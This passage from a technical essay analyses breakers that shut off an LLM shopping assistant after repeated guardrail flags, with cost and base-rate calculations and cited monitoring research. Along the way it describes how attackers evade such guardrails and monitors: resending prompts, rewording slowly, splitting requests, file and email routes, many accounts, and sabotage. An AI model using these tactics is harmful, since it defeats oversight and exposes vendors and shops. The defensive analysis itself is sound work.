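| Guardrail update | Let the new version block requests for a day before its flags count | Make more attempts during that day |
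| Specialist's work | Base the limit on the person's own record | Ask harmless but alarming questions for weeks to earn a higher limit |

These precautions apply to the vendor's own breaker. A test on a separate Azure resource might have protected Vidibor's production traffic, but Le's trouble deploying other models suggests that a provider's block can affect more than one deployment.

To keep automatic retries from tripping the breaker, the program can count exact copies of a flagged prompt as one flag. By itself, this would help an attacker if the outcome varies between tries, as it does when the guardrail checks the model's answers and the model words them differently each time. If one attempt in 200 succeeds on average, sending the same prompt 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once and add only one flag. To prevent this, the vendor can save the result and refuse every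 further copy without running the model. An innocent user then can't get an answer by resending the prompt, but an attacker has to change the wording, and each new version that is flagged adds to the count.

The vendor shouldn't count a group of similar prompts as one flag, even if it does so for identical prompts. Grouping them would help people who rephrase a wrongly blocked question, but an attack program that changes one word at a time could then run for hours and add only one flag to the count.

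If a flagged message is still in the conversation, the program can check the newest message separately and count no new trigger if it passes. This avoids penalising a user who has moved on to a harmless topic. But it also lets an attacker spread a forbidden request over several messages that each look harmless, so the vendor needs a second limit for whole conversations.

For documents and emails, the vendor has to know which text caused the flag. The guardrail can check the user's message and each document separately, so the program can attribute the flag to whoever supplied the text. If a product review sets off the guardrail, the program removes the review from the search until a person has read it, and the shopper's count stays at zero. Frichette likewise recommended removing the test string from user input, documents and tool results before the software combined them.

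A saboteur can still get a useful document removed by editing flagged text into it, but losing one document is much less serious than losing the whole chat. An attacker trying to extract something might upload a file containing the request, so flags on a file should count against the person who uploaded it. Emails are harder because the sender may have no account and can sometimes forge the address. If flags on emails count against nobody, an attacker can make unlimited attempts by email. The vendor can instead count these flags per mailbox and, at the limit, stop the assistant from reading new mail while the owner keeps the rest of the service.

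Checking each text separately doesn't catch Li and colleagues' documents, because the combination of document and question triggers the refusal. The vendor could rerun the question without the documents and clear the user if the model answers. But this would also clear someone trying to extract the wholesale price of a tyre, because that question is harmless without the supplier contract.

To keep one shopper from shutting down a shop, the vendor can count flags by authenticated user and cap how many each one adds to the shop's total. With a cap of two, the competitor who needs 18 flags has to use nine accounts instead of five. The vendor's server has to take the user's identity from the login. If it accepts an identifier from the browser, a saboteur can send another shopper's identifier and get that person cut off. Even with proper logins, someone who steals an account can use up its limit.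 The cap also reduces how much an extraction attacker with many accounts adds to the shop's total.

A saboteur can also exploit the rule that stops the whole service when five shops trip in the same hour. Twenty flagged messages, four at each of five shops, are enough, and they don't reach the user limit at any shop. The vendor could require flags from at least three users at each shop, so the saboteur would need 15 accounts, which cost $15 at the $1 each assumed earlier. The stricter rule would also miss a real attacker who uses one account at each shop. If the five-shop rule only alerts an engineer, as suggested earlier, the 20 messages waste the engineer's time but leave the chat running.

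## Weighing lost service against prevented extraction

Every trip costs somebody service, whether or not an attack is under way. To decide whether a trip is worth it, the vendor can compare that cost with the harm it would prevent. Let q be the probability that an attack is under way, H the harm that a trip would prevent if there is one, and C the cost of the outage to everyone in the breaker's scope. The vendor should trip the breaker when

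q × H > C

Suppose an hour without the assistant costs each of the 500 shops $200, and a trip lasts an hour. (These dollar amounts, like those that follow, are assumed.) A shop sends about 417 requests an hour, so each lost answer costs about 48 cents, and a user with 200 requests a day loses about $4. Dividing C by H gives the value of q above which a trip pays:

| Scope of the trip | Cost of one hour | If it prevents $50,000 of harm | If it prevents $1 million of harm |
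|---|---|---|---|
| One user | $4 | 0.008% | 0.0004% |
| One shop | $200 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| All 500 shops | $100,000 | Never | 10% |

If an attack would cost $50,000, a global trip is never worthwhile, because the outage costs more than the attack even if the attack is certain. If the attack would cost $1 million, a global trip is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 10%, provided an hour's outage is enough to stop it. If the feature has to stay off for six hours while staff block a wording that works everywhere, that threshold rises to 60%.

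The 0.4% break-even point for a single shop looks too low to act on because it accounts for only one isolated outage. At that threshold, 249 of every 250 trips could be false, and a shop that keeps losing its chat for no reason will eventually cancel its contract. If each false trip carries a 10% chance of losing a customer worth $20,000, C rises from $200 to about $2,200 and the break-even point rises to 4.4%.

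The vendor should also compare each trip with the next milder action. Suppose cutting off one user would prevent $45,000 of the $50,000 loss. Cutting off the whole shop would then prevent only another $5,000, at an extra cost of $196, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of extraction is above 3.9%. The vendor can make the same comparison for a weaker mode of service, which costs less than a full outage and usually prevents less.

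Research on intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins to computer networks, uses similar rules. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) count the cost of a response only when the alarm is false. In the notation used here, their condition is q × H > (1 − q) × C. The difference is negligible for a single shop but large for a global trip that prevents $50,000, which their rule allows when q is above 67%. Their rule suits a trip that affects only the attacker. When a trip also cuts off 500 innocent shops, they lose service whether or not the attack is real, so the vendor should count C in both cases.

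### How much harm is left to prevent

H is usually much smaller than the total damage an attack could do. Some of the damage has happened by the time the breaker trips, and the attacker may do the rest through another account. A rough formula is

H = D × (1 − s) × (1 − m)

where D is the damage from a completed attack, s the share already done and m the chance that the attacker finishes the job elsewhere. Say a competitor is copying a document store worth $50,000, has 60% of it when the breaker trips, and has a 70% chance of carrying on at another shop. H is then $6,000, and cutting off the shop pays only above 3.3%. If the attacker already has the whole of a short system prompt, s is 1 and no trip pays.

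*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2000) included the first of these corrections. In its *Cost Models* section, the cost of a correctly detected attack is the cost of the response plus a fraction of the damage, with the fraction depending on how far the attack has got. The paper also adds a penalty for treating a legitimate user as an intruder, which can equal the damage from a denial-of-service attack.

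Widening the breaker's scope lowers m but raises C. If sign-up is free, a user trip leaves m close to 1, but it can still be worthwhile. For example, if 99% of $50,000 in damage moves to another account, the trip still prevents the other $500, which justifies a $4 outage at any q above 0.8%.

For distillation, s can be much larger than the share of queries sent. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) trained a small language model on the question-and-answer pairs that a distiller would collect. Its accuracy on school mathematics started at 3.5% and rose by 7.5 percentage points after 1,000 queries, 10.4 after 3,000 and 15.9 after 10,000. A breaker that trips after a tenth of the planned 10,000 queries would leave the attacker with 47% of the accuracy gain. Another small model, which already had the skill but had to learn the answer format,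 gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and nothing more from 900. These were very small models on one kind of task, but the results suggest that the first answers help the attacker most.

The vendor can try to measure m. Khilar proposes slowing down a group of suspect accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test detected every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged an innocent team whose software switches accounts when one is slow in 82% to 98% of runs. The test also takes a quarter of a year, because it uses twelve weekly blocks.

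### How likely an attack is after a trip

Five flags don't reveal q by themselves. It also depends on how rare attackers are, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

q = a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here *a* is the share of users who are attackers on a given day, *d* is the chance that an attacker trips the breaker, and *f* is the chance that an innocent user does.

Suppose a service has 100,000 daily users, two of whom are attackers, and both attackers trip the breaker. If innocent users rephrase wrongly blocked questions as in the earlier example, about 20 of them also trip it that day. Two of the 22 accounts that tripped the breaker belong to attackers, so q is 9%.

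Cutting off all 22 can still be the right decision. A trip with a 9% chance of preventing $500 of harm has an expected benefit of $45 and costs the user $4. For a shop, the same 9% chance would justify a $200 outage only if the harm exceeded about $2,200.

The result is very sensitive to f. If wrong flags were independent, a limit of five a day would trip for only 2.3 innocent users in a million, and q would be 90% with the same attackers and breaker. A vendor who measures the guardrail's error rate on single messages and assumes independence will therefore believe that about 90% of tripped accounts belong to attackers, when the true share may be about 10%.

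Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did the same calculation in 2000 for a small computer network with a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless entry in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower that share to 58%, whereas raising false alarms on one harmless entry in 1,000 would lower it from 66% to about 2%. When attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms raises q far more than catching more attacks does.

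Axelsson also argued that people stop believing an alarm well before 50% of its warnings are false, citing studies of operators in power stations and mills. Such distrust doesn't affect an automatic breaker, but it could affect the staff who handle appeals. If 20 of every 22 cases involve innocent users, staff may get used to restoring everyone, including the two attackers.

Ulvila and Gaffney worked out an example with data from a 1998 test that simulated traffic at a US Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. They assumed that missing an intrusion was 500 times as harmful as answering a false alarm. The best setting for one detector then caught 72% of intrusions and raised false alarms on 0.015% of harmless sessions. By Bayes' rule, only about 24% of its alarms would be real, yet answering every alarm minimized expected harm. If more than 0.71% of sessions had been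 intrusions, treating every session as an intrusion would have done less harm, which is equivalent to switching off an LLM feature.

### What the 2023 trade-off analysis proves

A vendor would like to lower f without lowering d. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues studied how far that is possible for picture-matching detectors such as Blacklight. They proved two upper limits on the detection rate for a given false-positive rate.

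The first uses a simplified detector that rounds every number in a picture to the nearest whole number and flags exact matches. Ordinary pictures scatter a little around separate whole-number points, and the attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each of the d numbers in a picture. The limit is

detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d × (1 − false-positive rate)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a "picture" of a single number and β = 0.5, the detector can catch at most 68.6% of attack queries with 1% false positives, and 71.4% with 10%. More noise lowers the limit.

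This formula rules out almost nothing for a real image. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the power is practically zero and the limit is 100%. The last step of the proof seems to use the probability that every number moves far enough to round differently, although a change in one is enough to avoid an exact match. The published limit is still valid, but much looser than necessary. Using the probability that at least one number rounds differently would lower the limit for the same image and noise almost to the false-positive rate.

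The second result covers a wider class of detectors. It assumes that the distance between two pictures' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the pictures themselves. The detection rate then can't exceed the probability that the attacker's change is shorter than

(K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − false-positive rate)

where M is the average distance between two ordinary pictures. Attackers normally make changes far smaller than M, and for them this limit is also close to 100%. Reducing false positives from 1% to 0.1% shortens the distance by less than 1%. The theorem therefore shows which way the trade-off runs, but gives a vendor no usable estimate of its size.

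Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on a million pictures from each of two collections. At every setting, catching more attack queries meant more false positives, and noisier attacks made the trade-off worse. PIHA did better than Blacklight on the small pictures, but both did poorly on the large ones once the noise passed a low level. The noise also hindered the attacker by giving a poorer estimate of how to change the picture. Later work improved the trade-off with better features. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report average detection rates of 97% within three queries and 99% within five, again for attacks on image models.

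Little of the mathematics carries over to language models. A person who rewrites a prompt doesn't add random noise of a known size. The second theorem also defines a false positive for a single pair of pictures, but a busy service compares each message with many earlier ones. If one harmless pair in a million matched by chance, and the matches were independent, a message compared with a million earlier ones would have a 63% chance of a false match.

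Khilar derives a limit that does apply to text. Suppose that in a proportion π of weeks, a group of innocent accounts behaves exactly like the attacker's, and that the vendor accepts false alarms in a proportion α of weeks. Then no test of the queries alone can catch the attacker in more than α/π of weeks. If such groups appear in one week in ten and the vendor accepts false alarms in one week in a hundred, the limit is 10%. A better classifier can't raise this limit, but other evidence, such as payment details, can.

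In Khilar's tests on real chat logs, one detector raised the alarm in about 80% of weeks when three or ten accounts ran a standard mathematics test, as a customer comparing models might. It raised the alarm equally often for distillation. The detectors caught plain distillation spread over 50 accounts in 86% to 100% of weeks not used to design them, with false alarms in about 2%. But those 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts under observation. At shares of 2.5% or less, no detector had both a low false-alarm rate and a useful detection rate. The paper is a preprint by one researcher, who treated each network address as an account.

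### When the guardrail itself is down

If the guardrail fails, the breaker gets no flags, so its count stays at zero even during an attack. The vendor then has to choose between failing open, which lets requests through unchecked, and failing closed, which refuses them until the guardrail works again.

The cost rule also applies to the choice between failing open and failing closed. Failing closed costs a shop $200 an hour. If an attacker who could do $50,000 of harm is present in one of every 1,000 shop-hours, failing open has an expected cost of $50 an hour, so it is better. But attackers can sometimes cause the failure, for example with text that makes a guardrail write an endless analysis. If one failure in 50 is deliberate, the expected cost of failing open is at least $1,000. The break-even point is again 0.4%, or one failure in 250.

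When the guardrail fails for all 500 shops at once, the outage costs $100,000 an hour. If each shop has its own secrets, the possible harm grows in the same proportion, so the choice between failing open and failing closed doesn't change. If all the shops share one secret, the attacker can steal it only once, which favours failing open.

Most published products fail closed by default. If Amazon's guardrail service doesn't respond within five seconds, MuleSoft rejects the request unless the customer has chosen to let traffic through unmoderated. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* also returns an error instead of sending unchecked text to the model. LangWatch does the same, but customers can switch on an exception for low-stakes traffic. TrueFoundry offers both behaviours, though according to an older page of its documentation, it lets requests through by default.

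A guardrail failure can be hard to notice. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a developer posted an empty reply from OpenAI's interface, dated January 2024. The reply was marked as finished normally but included a filter error with the message "The contents are not filtered". A breaker that counts only blocked requests would have recorded neither a flag nor a fault. The vendor should log such errors separately and save unchecked requests so that the guardrail can examine them once it recovers. Any flags can count against the users who sent those requests.

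### When an outage can injure someone

On a health or crisis service, C includes the harm to people who can't get help. Suppose one in 100,000 people cut off from a crisis chat for an hour is seriously harmed, and the operator would spend $10 million to prevent one such case. This adds $100 to C for each trip that cuts off one user, so a trip that could prevent $50,000 of harm is worthwhile only if its chance of doing so is above about 0.2%.

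That average is misleading if the guardrail tends to flag the people in most danger, as a self-harm filter does. If one in 1,000 of the innocent people actually cut off comes to harm, a false trip costs $10,000 and the break-even point is about 17%. With q at 9%, as in the earlier example, the trip would pay on the first estimate and not on the second. (The second figure leaves out the attacker, whom the outage doesn't endanger.)

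Many operators will refuse to put a price on a life. When damage and response costs have no common unit, Lee and colleagues suggest first deciding which attacks shouldn't get a response, then setting the relative costs to match. For example, staff might agree never to cut off a possibly suicidal person at q = 10% to protect a document store worth $50,000. They have then valued the outage at more than $5,000 (10% of $50,000) and can check their other rules against that figure.

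Failing open is dangerous here too, because an unchecked model might give harmful advice. Lowering C is usually better than arguing about q. To lower C, the operator can handle self-harm flags separately, keep open a way to reach a person, put emergency numbers in the fixed message, and have the breaker cut off only the document store, which someone in crisis is unlikely to need.

### Testing a breaker before relying on it

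The vendor can start by having the breaker record trips without switching anything off. TrueFoundry recommends introducing guardrails in a similar order, first logging violations, then blocking them but letting requests through if the guardrail itself fails, and enforcing fully only where strict compliance requires it. During the breaker trial, the guardrail should keep blocking as usual, because people rephrase only after it blocks them.

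A few days without a false trip are weak evidence that false trips are rare. If no false trip occurs in n independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 100,000 users over three days would put it below 10 per million user-days. But users on the same day share a guardrail version and a sales campaign, so their trials are not independent. Khilar's test had no false alarms in 960 samples, which would suggest a rate below 0.3%. But the samples came from only 24 separate weeks, so the defensible upper limit was about 12%. A trial should therefore run through at least one guardrail update and one busy season.

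Replaying past traffic is faster and lets the vendor compare several limits on the same messages. The replay should keep whole weeks together, because shuffling messages between users or days breaks up the bursts that cause false trips. Khilar found that thresholds fixed on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. Choosing the limit on one period and testing it once on a later one also helps. During development, two of Khilar's detectors caught some campaigns padded with ordinary questions, but neither caught any in the later weeks. Of the 184 predictions Khilar wrote down before the experiments, 74 were wrong.

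Replaying old traffic can't show how users would have reacted to a trip, and that traffic may contain no known attacks, though the vendor can insert some. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, hid attacks by coding agents among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. Their monitor groups similar activity from different accounts and has a language model review suspicious groups. With 10 times as much harmless traffic, it caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and refused a request in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. With 100 times as much, it caught 66% of campaigns and refused a request in 1.5% of harmless conversations. A test with too little harmless traffic would therefore overstate the share of attacks the breaker catches.

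Recorded attacks don't adapt, so the vendor also needs human testers who can. Brown and colleagues had six testers attack their monitor for two months. They used 1,159 user IDs and could see all of the monitor's scores. The testers found that renaming files could split one attack across several groups and delay the review, and that ambiguous messages stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Each tester could open an isolated copy of the monitor, which kept the staged attacks out of the shared deployment's history. Without that isolation, staged attacks on a live breaker could trip it for a real shop or distort the shop's record of normal use.

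That record needs protection from real attackers too. When Khilar started with a small campaign and increased it during the calibration weeks, the most robust detector's success fell from 98% to 32%. The vendor can keep an old copy of the normal record and check whether the limits have drifted from it.

The vendor should also send a message certain to be flagged through every route into the product, and check that the count goes up each time. API7 warns that its guardrails don't check its file routes, and that its usage records don't show this gap. An attacker using such a route would never trip the breaker, and the dashboard would show nothing unusual.

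### Four measures

We found no published figures for these measures from a breaker in live use. The examples come from the earlier calculations, which use assumed numbers.

| Measure | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts before a trip | All the attacker's attempts, including those the guardrail misses | 5.6 on average, for a limit of five flags and a guardrail that catches nine in ten |
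| Data lost before a trip | Successful answers, or the share of a book or document store | 0.56 successful answers, for the same breaker |
| False trips per thousand user-days | Trips without an attack, divided by thousands of users active per day | 0.2, for a limit of five flags a day when some people rephrase |
| Tenant-hours lost | Hours of outage times the number of tenants cut off | 750 a year, from 1.5 false global trips of one hour each |

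The vendor should include attacks that never trip the breaker, or the first two measures will favor a breaker that catches only clumsy attackers. Brown and colleagues do this by counting a missed campaign's full length as its detection time. Partial outages are weighted by share of requests, so a user who sends 2% of a shop's requests and loses service for one hour adds 0.02 tenant-hours. At $200 each, the 750 tenant-hours in the table cost $150,000 a year, so the global breaker has to prevent at least that much harm each year to be worth having.

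The closest published measurements come from research prototypes. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, one setting of Brown and colleagues' monitor caught 85% of attack campaigns and refused a request in 4.3% of harmless conversations. A conventional monitor that caught as many campaigns refused a request in 9% of harmless conversations. At the 4.3% rate, a user who has five harmless conversations a day would get a wrong refusal about every five days, which would be far too often if each one switched off the feature.

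*Let Them Steal* (2026) reports a false-trigger rate for whole sessions. Its system builds up a suspicion score for each user and sets a trap for suspected extractors when the score exceeds 0.6. None of 500 simulated harmless sessions, each with 50 medical questions, triggered the trap. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be six per thousand sessions, which is 30 times the false-trip rate in the table. Some scores for people revising for an exam also came close to the limit, with 5% above 0.57.

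Khilar measured data lost by how much a distiller's model had learned when the first alarm went off. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week typically set off a weekly alarm in the first week, when the distiller's model had gained 8.8 percentage points. But that rule also raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs without a campaign. A stricter rule, which kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, took until the third week, when the distiller's model had gained 12.7 points.
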